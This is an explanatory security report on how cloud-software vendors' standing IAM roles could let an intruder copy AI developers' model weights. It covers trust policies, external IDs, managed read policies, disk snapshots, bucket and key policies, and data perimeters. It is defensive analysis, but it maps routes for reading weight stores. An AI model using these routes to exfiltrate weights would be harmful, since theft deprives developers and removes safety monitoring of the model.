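# Software vendors' standing read access to AI developers' cloud accounts

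## How software vendors get standing access to a customer's cloud accounts

Companies that use a public cloud, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, usually buy other software to watch for faults, track spending, scan for security weaknesses or organise data. Much of this software runs in the vendor's own cloud account, so the customer has to give the vendor access to some or all of its accounts. A cloud account holds a customer's storage, machines, identities and permissions, and large organisations have many of them. The customer normally grants access once, at set-up, and the vendor can then use it at any time without asking again. This is called standing access. On AWS it usually takes the form of a vendor role, an identity in the customer's account that the vendor's account is allowed to take on.

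AI developers have a particular reason to care who has this access, because copies of their models may be stored in the same accounts.

### What model weights are and where developers keep them

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running an existing model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being roughly three quarters of a word. These figures are old, but a thief who copies the weights still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the calculation, though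 RAND thinks it might be possible to work that out from the weights.

For the developer the loss is commercial. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the machines that serve a model, points out that a competitor could reuse a stolen model, train it further or sell access to it at almost no marginal cost. The public has a stake too. A developer that offers its model only over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse, whereas a thief with a private copy can run it with no restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can call the copy back. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets came top for importance. (Some of the authors work for a company that sells AI security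 services, as the paper discloses.)

Something close to weight theft has already happened through a supplier. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), Fireworks AI, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions in one month. The second came through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the intruders reached data that included incomplete weights belonging to some customers.

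OpenAI described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. That makes them easier to steal in full than a laboratory's know-how, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as held in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Developers tend to keep these files with their other very large files in object storage, the cloud's bulk storage service. On AWS, object storage sorts files into named containers called buckets. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) describes OpenAI's training runs saving a checkpoint, a copy of the run's current state, to Azure's object storage every several minutes, so that little work is lost if hardware fails. *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob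 Storage* (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024) shows the whole process using one storage layer, which holds raw data, training data, checkpoints and base model weights. Some copies may be stored elsewhere, since OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Compute* mentions in-house object stores as well as cloud ones.

Cloud storage applies the same kind of access rule to a model weights file as to a spreadsheet, so permission to read everything in storage includes the weights unless another rule excludes them. The weights can still be well protected. Microsoft reports that OpenAI limits access by role and encrypts its stored data twice, and RAND notes that terabytes of weights are harder to copy unnoticed than a small file.

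Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for limiting access to model weights, even among the developer's own staff, to people who need it and only for as long as they need it. Standing access for an outside company is hard to reconcile with that time limit.

### Roles and their two policies

AWS calls its permission system Identity and Access Management, or IAM. An ordinary IAM user has a password or long-lived access keys. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity that has its own permissions but no password or long-lived keys. Different people or programs can temporarily take on a role, giving up their own permissions while they use it, and AWS issues temporary credentials for each session.

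Every role has a trust policy, which sets who can take on the role and under what conditions, and a permissions policy, which sets what they can then do, such as read a particular bucket or list certain machines. The risk depends on both policies, because broad permissions do little harm if nobody outside can take on the role, and a careless trust policy matters less if the role can do almost nothing.

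When the role and its user belong to different accounts, an administrator of the user's account must also allow that user or program to take on the role. The customer therefore chooses which company gets access, and the company chooses which of its people and programs can use it. A customer can restrict access further by naming one specific role in the vendor's account instead of the whole account, but according to AWS's *AssumeRole*, roles of this sort usually trust everyone in the other account.

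### Connecting a vendor, step by step

AWS is a good example because its documentation spells out the procedure and a leading AI developer depends on it. Anthropic calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider". AWS's guide to third-party access uses an invented vendor, Example Corp, which a customer hires to monitor its account and help cut its costs.

1. Example Corp sends the customer its AWS account number and an external ID, a string that it has assigned to this customer and to no other. It also states which permissions it needs.
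2. The customer creates a role. The trust policy names Example Corp's account number and requires the external ID. The permissions policy in AWS's example grants read-only access to every resource in the account.
3. The customer sends back the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which is its full address, and Example Corp stores it.
4. Whenever Example Corp wants access, it sends AWS a request named AssumeRole, which contains the ARN, the external ID and a session name that the customer can later find in its logs.
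5. AWS compares the request with the trust policy. If they match, it returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. Example Corp attaches these to everything it then asks for, and AWS checks each request against the role's permissions.

The customer may write little of the role's configuration itself. Dileepan and McDowell, in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others*, strongly recommend that the vendor supply a template that creates the role automatically. Templates prevent mistakes in the trust policy, but the vendor then drafts the list of permissions, and the customer may accept it without reading it closely.

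The trust policy from step 2 is short. The notes after the slashes are explanation, and a real policy has none.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",                // version of the policy language
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Allow",                    // this rule grants something
    "Principal": {"AWS": "111122223333"}, // to whom: Example Corp's account
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",           // what: taking on this role
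    "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
      "sts:ExternalId": "12345"           // only if the request has this ID
    }}
  }
}
```

The access has no end date, and the customer does not approve each session. A trust policy can require a one-time code from a physical or virtual device, but a vendor's software collects data automatically, with nobody there to enter the code.

The credentials last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. If the caller is itself using a role, AWS caps the session at one hour, and this probably applies to many vendors, whose software runs in the cloud under its own role. But AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that a user can request new credentials before or after the old ones expire, as long as it still has permission to do so. AWS's guide to using these credentials notes that some of its programming kits refresh them automatically.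 A vendor that keeps its permission can therefore renew its access indefinitely.

Short sessions help a great deal if someone steals one set of credentials, because those credentials expire after an hour or so. They help much less if someone gains control of the vendor's systems that make the AssumeRole request, because that intruder can request new credentials just as the vendor does. AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* recommends just-in-time access for third parties, meaning access that exists only when it is needed, but then gives instructions for building a role that the vendor can use at any time.

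The customer ends the arrangement by deleting the role or removing its permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a customer who revokes current sessions must also change the role's permissions, and that the change may need a few minutes to take effect.

### The confused deputy and the external ID

The external ID looks like a password but has a different purpose. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses the example of a vendor, Example Corp, that serves many customers from one AWS account. Each customer has a role that trusts this account, and the page describes what could happen if none of those roles required an external ID.

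Suppose an honest customer has given Example Corp the ARN of its role. A dishonest customer signs up for the same service and, when asked for the ARN of its own role, enters the honest customer's, which it has learned or guessed (ARNs are not secret). Example Corp's software assumes that role, as it is authorized to do, and reads the honest customer's account on the dishonest customer's behalf. Nobody has broken into Example Corp or stolen a credential. Example Corp is the "deputy", a trusted party with its own access, and it is confused about whom it is acting for.

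Example Corp assigns the external ID 12345 to the honest customer and 67890 to the dishonest one, and it includes the ID of the customer it is working for in every AssumeRole request. The honest customer's trust policy requires 12345. If the dishonest customer submits the ARN of the honest customer's role, Example Corp sends the request with 67890 and AWS refuses it.

The external ID protects customers only if the vendor handles it correctly. If two customers share an ID, either can reach the other's account. If customers can choose or edit their IDs, a dishonest one can enter another customer's ID along with that customer's role ARN. If a customer leaves the ID condition out of its trust policy, the role accepts the vendor's request whatever ID it contains. AWS's guide and Dileepan and McDowell therefore advise vendors to try each new role without the correct ID and to reject the customer's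 configuration if the attempt succeeds. Researchers have tested vendors and found that many did not follow this advice.

AWS's documentation describes the external ID somewhat inconsistently. According to the confused deputy page, the vendor must generate the ID, while the page on sharing with third parties lets either side do so if the vendor enforces uniqueness. The AssumeRole page describes it almost as a passphrase that admits only those people in the vendor's account who know it. The third-party guide, however, states that AWS does not treat the ID as a secret and that anyone with permission to view the role can see it. This last description fits the design best. The vendor needs every customer's ARN and external ID to do its job, so an intruder in the systems that make these requests would probably have them too. The ID protects the vendor's customers from one another but does not defend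 against a breach of the vendor.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure, the other two large clouds, have much the same arrangement under other names. On Google Cloud, programs act through service accounts, which are identities for software instead of people. The vendor creates one and sends the customer its address, which looks like an e-mail address. The customer then grants that address permissions on a project or on its whole organisation, or lets it impersonate a service account that the customer has made, which is closer to AssumeRole. On Azure, the vendor registers an application in its own tenant (an organisation's directory of identities) and opens it to other tenants. Once an administrator at the customer consents, Azure creates an identity for the application in the customer's tenant, and the customer assigns roles to that identity. The vendor signs in with a secret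 or certificate that it keeps itself, and the same one may work for many customers. Both clouds also allow a cruder method, in which the customer generates a long-lived key and gives it to the vendor. For example, anyone who has an Azure storage account key can access all the data in that storage account until the customer replaces the key. AWS also has long-lived keys, and advises customers not to give them to third parties.

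### Four kinds of vendor

Monitoring vendors collect measurements and logs so that engineers can see when something fails or slows down. Dileepan and McDowell's example is a log management product whose programs run in the vendor's account and read logs from many customers' accounts. Such a vendor needs the logs and measurements, and usually a list of the machines and services they come from. It has no obvious need to open stored files.

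Cost management vendors use billing records and an inventory of what the customer runs and how busy it is to point out idle machines or cheaper options. They don't need the contents of files either. Kion's *Adding an External ID to your Trust Policy*, which documents a product that handles billing, shows how a trust policy can end up without its external ID condition. Kion generates the external ID and sometimes adds it automatically, but the customer may have to add it by hand in other cases, including for new billing sources.

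Access for security scanners is hard to limit. A scanner that looks for buckets open to the public has to see the settings of every bucket, so it needs access across the whole account, and often across every account the company has. AWS lists audits by outside parties among the uses for roles. Reading settings does not require reading files, but some scanners also examine copies of disks for malware and outdated software, or open stored files to look for passwords and personal data. These scanners need broad access to contents because the customer is paying for them to find things it does not know about.

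Data platforms store, organise or process a customer's data, so they have to read its contents to provide their service. For example, Weights & Biases sells software that AI teams use to record training runs. *Bring your own bucket with CoreWeave AI Object Storage* explains that customers can have the software keep files in a bucket they configure, and mentions downloading model checkpoints as one use. A connection like this may give the vendor access to model weights because the customer set it up to do so. The connection may also work without a vendor role, since AWS lets customers give another company's account access to a bucket by attaching a policy to the bucket itself. A developer that lists only its roles would miss such a connection.

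## What vendors' published role policies allow them to read

Many vendors publish set-up instructions that list the permissions a customer should attach to the vendor role, so a developer can check before connecting a product whether the vendor could open a weights file.

An AWS permission consists of a service name, a colon and an action. S3 (Simple Storage Service) is AWS's object storage, so `s3:ListBucket` lets a role see the names of the files in a bucket, and `s3:GetObject` lets it download them. An asterisk stands for any ending, so `s3:Get*` covers every S3 action that begins with "Get", including GetObject. Many other Get actions return only settings, such as whether a bucket keeps old versions of its files, so a reader can't tell from the word "Get" alone whether a role can see contents or only metadata.

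"Read-only" is not much better as a guide. On AWS it means that a role can't create, change or delete anything, but stealing weights doesn't require any of those actions.

### AWS's ready-made policies

AWS writes permissions policies for common jobs, which it calls managed policies, and some vendors ask customers to attach one of these instead of a custom list.

ReadOnlyAccess is the broadest of the read-only policies. AWS intends it for someone who needs to read every resource in an account, and warns that this includes the data in S3 buckets and in DynamoDB, one of its databases. Version 185, from May 2026, allows `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*`, so a vendor with this policy can open any file in the account's ordinary buckets unless another rule stops it.

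The policy is stricter for some other services. A role with the policy can list the passwords and keys a customer keeps in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for them, but can't read them. It can see the settings of S3 Express buckets, a faster type, but lacks the permission to start a session for reading their files. AWS evidently considers passwords too sensitive for a general read-only policy, but not ordinary S3 files, including any model weights stored there.

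ReadOnlyAccess also lets a role receive messages from queues and read values in Parameter Store, where engineers keep configuration settings and sometimes passwords. A vendor that can't open a weight store directly might find a credential there that gives it access. Reading an encrypted value requires additional permission to use its key.

According to AWS, a user with ViewOnlyAccess can list resources and see basic facts about them but can't read their contents. AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, recommends it for listing and describing resources "without data read permissions". One line of AWS's documentation summarises the policy as granting List, Describe, Get, View and Lookup actions, which is confusing because the action that opens an S3 file begins with Get. Both statements can be true, since a policy can include one service's Get actions and leave out another's.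 A customer can check the S3 entries in the policy itself to be certain.

SecurityAudit is for people who check whether an account meets security requirements. AWS describes it as permission to view the configuration of many services and to review their logs, which is not a general right to open stored files. The security company Data Theorem tells customers in its *Overview of AWS SecurityAudit Role* that the role "cannot read any data". Michael Trestman, in a published risk assessment of the policy, found that most of its permissions return only descriptions but that several can show application data in specific cases, possibly including personal information. Trestman is probably more accurate, because logs contain whatever a program writes to them. The disagreement matters little for weights, since nobody writes files of many gigabytes to a log. But an intruder with SecurityAudit would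 learn a good deal about where a customer keeps things and how well it protects them.

A customer who attaches an AWS managed policy also accepts AWS's later changes to it, because AWS applies them to every identity that uses the policy. AWS changes *ReadOnlyAccess* often. Version 188, dated 21 July 2026, has at least fourteen permissions for AWS's service for running AI agents that version 185 lacked two months earlier. A vendor that already had the policy in May gained these permissions without asking for them. A customer can avoid this by using its own copy of the policy, which AWS doesn't update, but the vendor's product may then be unable to read new services.

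### Direct file reads

The simplest way for a vendor to obtain model weights is to read the file in the developer's storage bucket, and vendors differ widely in whether their published role policies request permission to do this.

Astra, which sells security testing, publishes a *How-To* on creating a "security auditor role" that tells customers to attach both the SecurityAudit and ReadOnlyAccess policies. SecurityAudit alone would fit the title, but ReadOnlyAccess also lets Astra read the customer's files. Although the title refers to a role, the instructions create an IAM user, so Astra may receive long-lived keys, which AWS advises customers not to give to third parties. Other vendors also request ReadOnlyAccess, according to a count by the cloud security company Wiz.

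Policies for a single service can be just as broad. AWS's *AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess* has only five entries, but they include `s3:Get*` and apply to every bucket. Someone who grants it expecting to share only bucket settings would also let the recipient read the files.

In an older case, the policy's name was even less informative. *Keep Your S3 Safe from CloudTrail Auditors*, by the security company Tenable, describes AWSCloudTrailReadOnlyAccess, a managed policy that allowed access to data in S3 as well as to CloudTrail, AWS's record of who did what in an account. Tenable ran a quick search and found several vendors that used the policy. One supplied a template that attached it automatically, along with read-only policies for machines, databases, performance measurements and two AWS tools for reducing costs. This mix suggests a cost management product, which would not need the contents of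 most buckets. Tenable doubted that many customers would check what such a policy allows.

In June 2022 AWS created the policy AWSCloudTrail_ReadOnlyAccess, which lists only CloudTrail actions. A vendor role created before then may still have the older policy, AWSCloudTrailReadOnlyAccess, whose name lacks the underscore.

Other vendors ask to open files but only in certain buckets. Alert Logic, which sells security monitoring, publishes a policy that lets it list one bucket, open the files in it and decrypt them with the key that protects the customer's CloudTrail logs. The customer fills in the names of the bucket and the key. If the bucket contains only logs, the policy doesn't let Alert Logic read the model weights. If someone enters asterisks instead to get the connection working quickly, the policy covers every bucket in the account and any key whose own rules permit its use.

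Cloudaware, a cloud management company, also leaves separate blanks in its template for the CloudTrail bucket and the billing bucket. A cost product usually has a good reason to read billing files, because AWS can deliver detailed billing reports to a bucket. The template also has a field for an external ID.

For the rest of the account, Cloudaware supplies read-only policies that rely heavily on abbreviated action names, including `ec2:GetC*` for EC2, AWS's service for renting machines. That pattern allows Cloudaware to look up reserved capacity, which a cost product might well need, but also to read the text a machine has printed on its console and take a screenshot of the console. Neither console action gives access to model weights, but a customer who doesn't know EC2's action names would not learn from the policy that it allows them. The pattern will also cover any action that AWS later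 gives a matching name.

By contrast, the security scanner AccuKnox lists 403 read-only permissions in its *AWS IAM Permissions Reference*, grouped by service, with a reason for each. AccuKnox states that the scanner never reads the contents of stored files. Customers can check this by searching the list for GetObject and for patterns that would include it. If the permission is missing, AWS will refuse the request whoever makes it. This matters most after a breach, because an intruder in the vendor's systems would still have only the role's permissions.

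The number of permissions is a poor measure of the risk. AccuKnox's 403 permissions include no right to open files, while the five entries in AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess allow a vendor to open all of them. Security scanners can do useful work from descriptions alone, as AccuKnox does. Data Theorem requires only SecurityAudit, and the basic role of the compliance company Transilience has only that policy. Pothamsetty's *Transilience Role Details on Security Audit (Read)* describes that role as a way to collect evidence and check configurations.

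### Container images and copies of disks

Transilience also has a larger role. Pothamsetty's *Transilience Role Details on Security Audit (Read), ECR (Read)* lists eight policies for it, all read-only, and gives exactly the same purpose for it as for the role with one policy.

One of the additional policies lets Transilience fetch container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and scan them for vulnerabilities. Pothamsetty describes the policy's S3 access as limited to bucket configuration. But some teams that serve models put the weights inside the image, so that a new machine can start after a single download. In that case, the vendor could obtain the weights from the image without opening any buckets.

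Vendors can also read data through copies of disks. Some security scanners work without installing software on the customer's machines, which vendors call agentless scanning. The vendor uses its role to have AWS take a snapshot, a copy of a machine's disk at one moment. A separate machine searches the snapshot, and the vendor then deletes it.

The scan doesn't alter the customer's machine, so a vendor can reasonably describe the product as read-only. The role still needs permission to create snapshots, and ReadOnlyAccess includes no rights to create or delete. A customer can recognise this kind of scanning in a permissions list by the rights to create snapshots and to change who can use them.

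If the scanning machine runs in the customer's account, the vendor may receive only the findings. If it runs in the vendor's account, the role needs permission to share the snapshot outside the customer's account, and a copy of the whole disk leaves the customer's control. Encrypting the snapshot can prevent this, because the vendor must then also be able to use the key.

Such a copy may contain model weights, depending on how the developer runs its models. A machine that serves a model may keep the weights on its disk so that it can restart quickly. A developer could restrict its weights bucket to a handful of people and still expose the weights through one serving machine's disk, because the bucket's rules don't apply to files that the machine has already downloaded. However, AWS's disk snapshots cover only network disks. They leave out shared file systems, which have their own backups,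 and the disks built into the host computer, which many machines with AI chips use for fast temporary storage.

### Storage connections and experiment trackers

To connect a data platform such as Databricks or Snowflake, a customer typically chooses a bucket, creates a role that can read it and often write to it, and gives the platform the role's ARN. The platform then opens files whenever someone runs a query or a job. The role needs to read file contents for this, so a check for excessive permissions may not flag it.

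The main risk is that the bucket contains more than the customer had in mind. A research team might connect a bucket because its training data is there. If the developer keeps its checkpoints alongside that data, the platform can read them too, unless the customer has limited the role to particular folders. (Strictly, S3 has no folders, and the limit applies to the first part of each file's name.)

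A connection also changes who within the developer's company can read the files. People who use the platform reach the bucket through the platform's role, so an employee with no AWS permissions for that bucket may be able to open its files there if the platform's access settings allow it.

Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases can store model checkpoints along with training measurements. If a customer's training script uploads checkpoints and the customer hasn't connected its own storage bucket, the vendor holds copies of the weights in its own cloud account.

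In that case the vendor needs no role in the developer's account, because the training script uploads the files using the developer's own credentials for the tracker. Reviewing every vendor role would not reveal the uploads, and removing a role would not bring the files back. One engineer's settings in a script can be enough to start the uploads. The developer can avoid this by having the tracker record only a checkpoint's address, so that anyone who wants the file still needs separate permission to open it.

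### Requests and needs by kind of vendor

The table separates experiment trackers from other data platforms, and scanners that read only settings from scanners that read contents, because their role policies allow them to read different things.

| Vendor kind | Access requested by default | Access the product needs | Could weight stores fall within it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alert Logic: files in one log bucket, and one key | Measurements, logs and a list of machines | Only if the customer names too broad a bucket or keeps weights with its logs |
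| Cost management | Cloudaware: descriptions across the account, plus billing and CloudTrail buckets | Billing records and an inventory | Only if weights share those buckets, or the role also has a broad managed policy |
| Security scanning of settings | Data Theorem: SecurityAudit. AccuKnox: 403 named permissions. Astra: SecurityAudit and ReadOnlyAccess | Settings across the whole account | Yes with ReadOnlyAccess; otherwise the vendor sees only where they are |
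| Security scanning of contents | Pothamsetty: container images. Agentless scanners: snapshots of disks | Images, disks or files, depending on the scan | Yes, if weights are in what the vendor scans |
| Data platforms | Reading, and often writing, in the buckets that the customer connects | The same | Yes, if a connected bucket contains weights |
| Experiment trackers | Often no role, because the customer uploads files | Measurements, and any files the team wants to keep | Yes, and the vendor may hold copies itself |

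The examples come mostly from smaller companies. The policies of AccuKnox, Astra, Data Theorem and Transilience don't show what a market leader such as Datadog or Wiz requests, so a developer would need to read the instructions for the products it uses.

### What customers grant in practice

A set-up document shows what a vendor asked for on a particular date. Customers can grant less, for example by deleting lines from a template or connecting only accounts that contain no weights. They can also grant more. Customers can't edit a managed policy, so if the vendor's product needs a permission that the policy lacks, the advice on AWS re:Post is to attach a second policy. A role may collect several of these extra policies over the years, and the vendor's current instructions wouldn't mention any that an engineer added to fix a fault.

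A published policy may also not match the roles that existing customers have already created, because those roles don't necessarily change when the vendor shortens its list of permissions. A vendor with a narrow policy today might still have broad access to the accounts of customers who signed up years ago. Roles can also remain after the contract ends if nobody deletes them.

AWS's advice gives customers some reason to start with broad permissions. It recommends custom policies as the most secure choice but says they take time and expertise. As an easier start, it suggests attaching a managed policy, using its Access Analyzer tool to see which permissions people use, and then writing a narrower policy. A customer that connects a vendor with ReadOnlyAccess and never writes the narrower policy lets that vendor read its files, and this access would be visible only in the customer's account.

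## How access rules connect a vendor breach to model weights

If an intruder breaks into a vendor, the AI developer's own access rules largely determine whether the intruder can also copy the developer's model weights. AWS documents how it applies these rules, so a developer can work out from its settings whether an intruder could reach its weights this way.

AWS refuses a role's request unless a policy allows it, and one applicable denial overrides any number of permissions (AWS, 2025).

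### Five conditions

An intruder in a vendor's systems can read weights directly through a vendor role only if all of the following hold:

1. The intruder controls an identity that the role's trust policy accepts.
2. The intruder knows the role's ARN, and its external ID if the trust policy requires one.
3. The role has permission to read a weight store.
4. The role is able to decrypt the files there.
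5. No other rule denies the request.

The vendor's software needs an identity that the customer's role trusts, the role's ARN and the external ID for its ordinary work, so an intruder who controls the software has all three. The customer's configuration determines whether the role can read and decrypt the weights and whether another rule blocks that access.

Checking these conditions can show that a path exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it. That likelihood also depends on how often intruders breach vendors (some breaches have already reached customers' cloud data), how far they get and whether they want weights. Guessing a probability for each condition and multiplying them would be unreliable, because the conditions are probably correlated. For example, a team that attached ReadOnlyAccess in a hurry is also more likely to have left encryption on its default setting.

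Finding that a role has no permission to decrypt the weights is more informative than finding that it does, because AWS will refuse the request however skilled the intruder is. The finding applies only to that role, and only until someone changes a setting.

### What a breach of the vendor provides

Trust policies usually name the vendor's whole account. AWS's notation for this ends in "root", as the security company Praetorian points out in *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*. Although "root" is also the name of an account's most powerful user, the notation covers any identity that the vendor's administrators allow to take on the customer's role. An intruder therefore needs to control one such identity, or be able to give another identity the same right. Praetorian notes that even if the trust policy names a single vendor role, powerful identities in the vendor's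 account could still take on the vendor role.

Many vendor breaches don't give the attacker the vendor's access to customers' cloud accounts. The attacker may steal only a customer list, or a login to the vendor's dashboard, which shows information such as cost charts or security findings but not everything the role could read. But Praetorian warns that common flaws in a vendor's website could let an attacker bypass the dashboard and use the role's full permissions.

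The external ID offers almost no protection once an intruder controls the vendor's software, because the software sends the right ID with every request. AWS designed the ID to stop one of the vendor's customers from using the vendor to reach another's account. AWS cannot tell whether the software is making a request for the vendor or for an intruder.

The intruder might not need the vendor's customer database. According to Praetorian, the CloudTrail logs in the vendor's account contain every customer's role ARN and external ID, because AWS records both in plain text. An intruder who could read only the logs still could not assume those roles without an identity they trust.

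Praetorian advises vendors to protect external IDs as they would a private key, although AWS doesn't treat them as secrets. Secrecy does little against a breach of the vendor, because the vendor's software has to read the IDs to work. Changing the IDs after a breach doesn't help much either, because an intruder who is still in the vendor's systems can read the new ones, and one who has lost control of the vendor's identity can't use any of the IDs.

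The number of vendors or roles without external IDs measures the risk that one customer could reach another's account, not the risk from a breach of the vendor.

### When a role's permissions reach a weight store

A bucket can have its own policy, so a role's permissions policy does not always determine what the role can read. How the two policies combine depends on whether the role and the bucket are in the same account.

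If the vendor's role and the bucket are in the same account, permission from either the role's policy or the bucket's policy is enough. AWS gives an example of a bucket policy that shares a bucket with every account in an organisation (a company's accounts grouped under one management). AWS adds an optional condition that excludes the account that owns the bucket, and warns that without this condition, any identity in that account can read the bucket, even if the identity's own policy doesn't mention the bucket. This applies to vendor roles too. A customer that has searched a security scanner's permissions for GetObject, as AccuKnox's customers can, should also check the bucket policies in the same account.

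According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, when a role and a bucket are in different accounts, both accounts must allow the request. Keeping weights in a separate account is therefore a real barrier. A vendor with ReadOnlyAccess in a test account can't read a bucket in the weights account unless that bucket's policy allows it.

Sharing a bucket with the whole organisation removes much of this protection. The example bucket policy admits any identity in the organisation whose own policy allows the read, as ReadOnlyAccess does. If a research team shares its checkpoint bucket this way so that other teams can use the checkpoints, a monitoring vendor connected only to the test account can read them too.

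A vendor role can gain access to model weights without anyone changing the role. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025) explains that AWS evaluates permissions when a request arrives, so a policy that covers all resources also covers those the account gains access to later. A developer could review a vendor role when connecting the product and find no route to any weights, but the role could reach some a year later because another team shared a bucket with the account.

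### Why AWS treats the vendor as an insider

A rule such as "only our organisation can read our storage" would not exclude a vendor's role in the customer's account, though many security teams would expect it to. Such rules are part of a data perimeter. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines trusted identities as the roles and users in the customer's own accounts, plus AWS services acting for the customer. That definition includes the vendor role.

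Once the vendor assumes the role, AWS applies its access rules to the role, not the vendor's own identity. When someone makes a request with a role, AWS reports the role's ARN, "not the ARN of the user that assumed the role". AWS also checks the account and organisation the role belongs to, which are the customer's.

AWS publishes a sample resource control policy, a rule that applies across an organisation, which denies S3 requests from identities outside the organisation. Vendors and strangers fare differently under it:

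| Request | Identity that AWS checks | Does the sample rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens a file in a bucket that someone made public by mistake | The stranger's | Yes |
| A vendor opens a file through a bucket policy that names the vendor's account | The vendor's | Yes, unless the customer adds an exception |
| A vendor asks to take on a role in the customer's account | The vendor's | No, because the rule covers only S3 |
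| A vendor opens a file while using that role | The customer's role | No |

A customer that shares one bucket directly with a vendor has to add the vendor's account to the rule as an exception, where a reviewer can see it, but a customer that gives the vendor a role with ReadOnlyAccess to every bucket in the account needs no exception. The exceptions are therefore an incomplete list of the outside companies that can read the customer's storage. The customer can check the vendor's own identity only when the vendor asks to take on the role, and that check requires a separate rule.

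AWS calls these perimeter controls coarse-grained and tells customers to keep narrowing individual permissions. The sample rule limits the damage when an employee opens a bucket to the wrong people, as AWS intended.

Few organisations have even this rule. Mooney's *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations* cites a 2025 report by the monitoring company Datadog that found about 40% of organisations use data perimeters, mostly by attaching rules to individual resources. Fewer than 1% of those organisations use the recommended organisation-wide rules. A bucket policy that checks only that the caller belongs to the organisation also admits vendor roles.

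The vendor role's position as an insider also makes it subject to service control policies, another kind of organisation-wide rule, which cap what identities in the organisation's accounts can do. A customer can use one to deny the vendor role access to the weights even if someone later gives the role broader permissions.

The main exception is the management account, from which a company runs its AWS organisation. Service control policies don't restrict identities in that account, and AWS notes that resource control policies don't protect resources there. Cost management vendors often ask for a role in this account because it holds the organisation's combined bills. Weights kept in the same account would have neither protection.

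### Why limits on outgoing traffic don't apply

Model weights are large, so a developer can make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At 100 megabits per second, for example, sending out 2 terabytes would take about 44 hours. The limit helps against an intruder who has to move the weights through one of the developer's machines.

A vendor's request goes directly to S3, which has its own public internet addresses outside the developer's private network and accepts requests from anyone with sufficient credentials and permissions. S3 sends the file straight back to the vendor's machine. None of the data passes through the developer's firewall, so the firewall can't block or slow the transfer.

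AWS also lets customers set rules on a VPC endpoint, which is a private connection from the customer's cloud network to a service such as S3. These rules have the same limit. Mooney explains that they don't apply to a request made with stolen credentials from outside the customer's network, because that request goes to AWS's public address.

A network rule applies to a vendor if the customer attaches it to the storage or to the role. AWS's example policy refuses S3 requests unless they come from the company's own networks or from AWS services, which would stop the vendor's software from opening files. If the customer wants the product to read some files, it has to allow the vendor's network, and AWS's extended example includes exceptions for trusted partners. The exception also lets in requests from an intruder working on the vendor's machines. The rule still helps if the intruder takes the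 temporary credentials and tries to use them from another network.

AWS recommends applying network rules only to the identities with the highest risk of misuse, because a rule for every identity could interrupt AWS's own services. In its example, an administrator tags each of these identities, so the rule won't cover a vendor role unless someone tags it.

### Default encryption and customer-managed keys

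A developer can truthfully say that it encrypts all its weights and still let a vendor read them. S3 has encrypted every new file automatically since January 2023. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains that S3 encrypts a file as it writes it to disk and decrypts it for anyone with permission to access it. The encryption therefore protects the weights from someone who steals a disk from a data centre, but not from a vendor with permission to open the file.

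Customers can instead use AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), where each key has a policy that controls who may use it. Some KMS keys belong to AWS and others to the customer, and this affects vendors' access.

If the customer chooses KMS encryption without naming a key, S3 uses one that AWS creates and manages in the customer's account. AWS states that files encrypted with such a key can't be shared with other accounts. When CloudQuery, a data software company, tested this with a role in another account, AWS refused access. A vendor role, however, is in the customer's account. The key policy that CloudQuery published lets every identity in the account that has permission to use S3 use the key, and this can include a vendor role.

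With a customer-managed key, the customer writes the key's policy. According to AWS, S3 checks whether the user or role requesting a file has permission to decrypt with that file's key as well as permission to open the file. ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include permission to decrypt with a customer-managed key, so a vendor with only ReadOnlyAccess would normally get an error instead of the weights.

The protection depends on the key policy. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, if a customer creates a key through software without writing a policy, the default lets the account's administrators grant access to the key through ordinary permissions policies. If one of the vendor role's policies allows decryption with all keys, perhaps because an engineer added that permission to fix a fault, the role can use this key too.

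A stricter key policy leaves out that general statement and names the roles that may decrypt. Ordinary permissions policies then can't grant access to the key. In an exercise published by AWS, removing a role from the key policy was enough to stop applications using that role from reading the bucket. But a customer that deletes the only identity named in the policy has to ask AWS for help to regain control of the key. Key administrators can also still change the policy or give others permission to use the key.

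| Encryption of the weights | Who writes the key's rules | Can a vendor role in the same account read them with only ReadOnlyAccess? |
|---|---|---|
| S3's default | AWS | Yes |
| KMS with a key that AWS manages | AWS | Yes |
| KMS with a customer-managed key and the default key policy | The customer | No, unless another policy lets the role decrypt |
| KMS with a customer-managed key that only named roles can use | The customer | No, unless the key policy names the vendor role |

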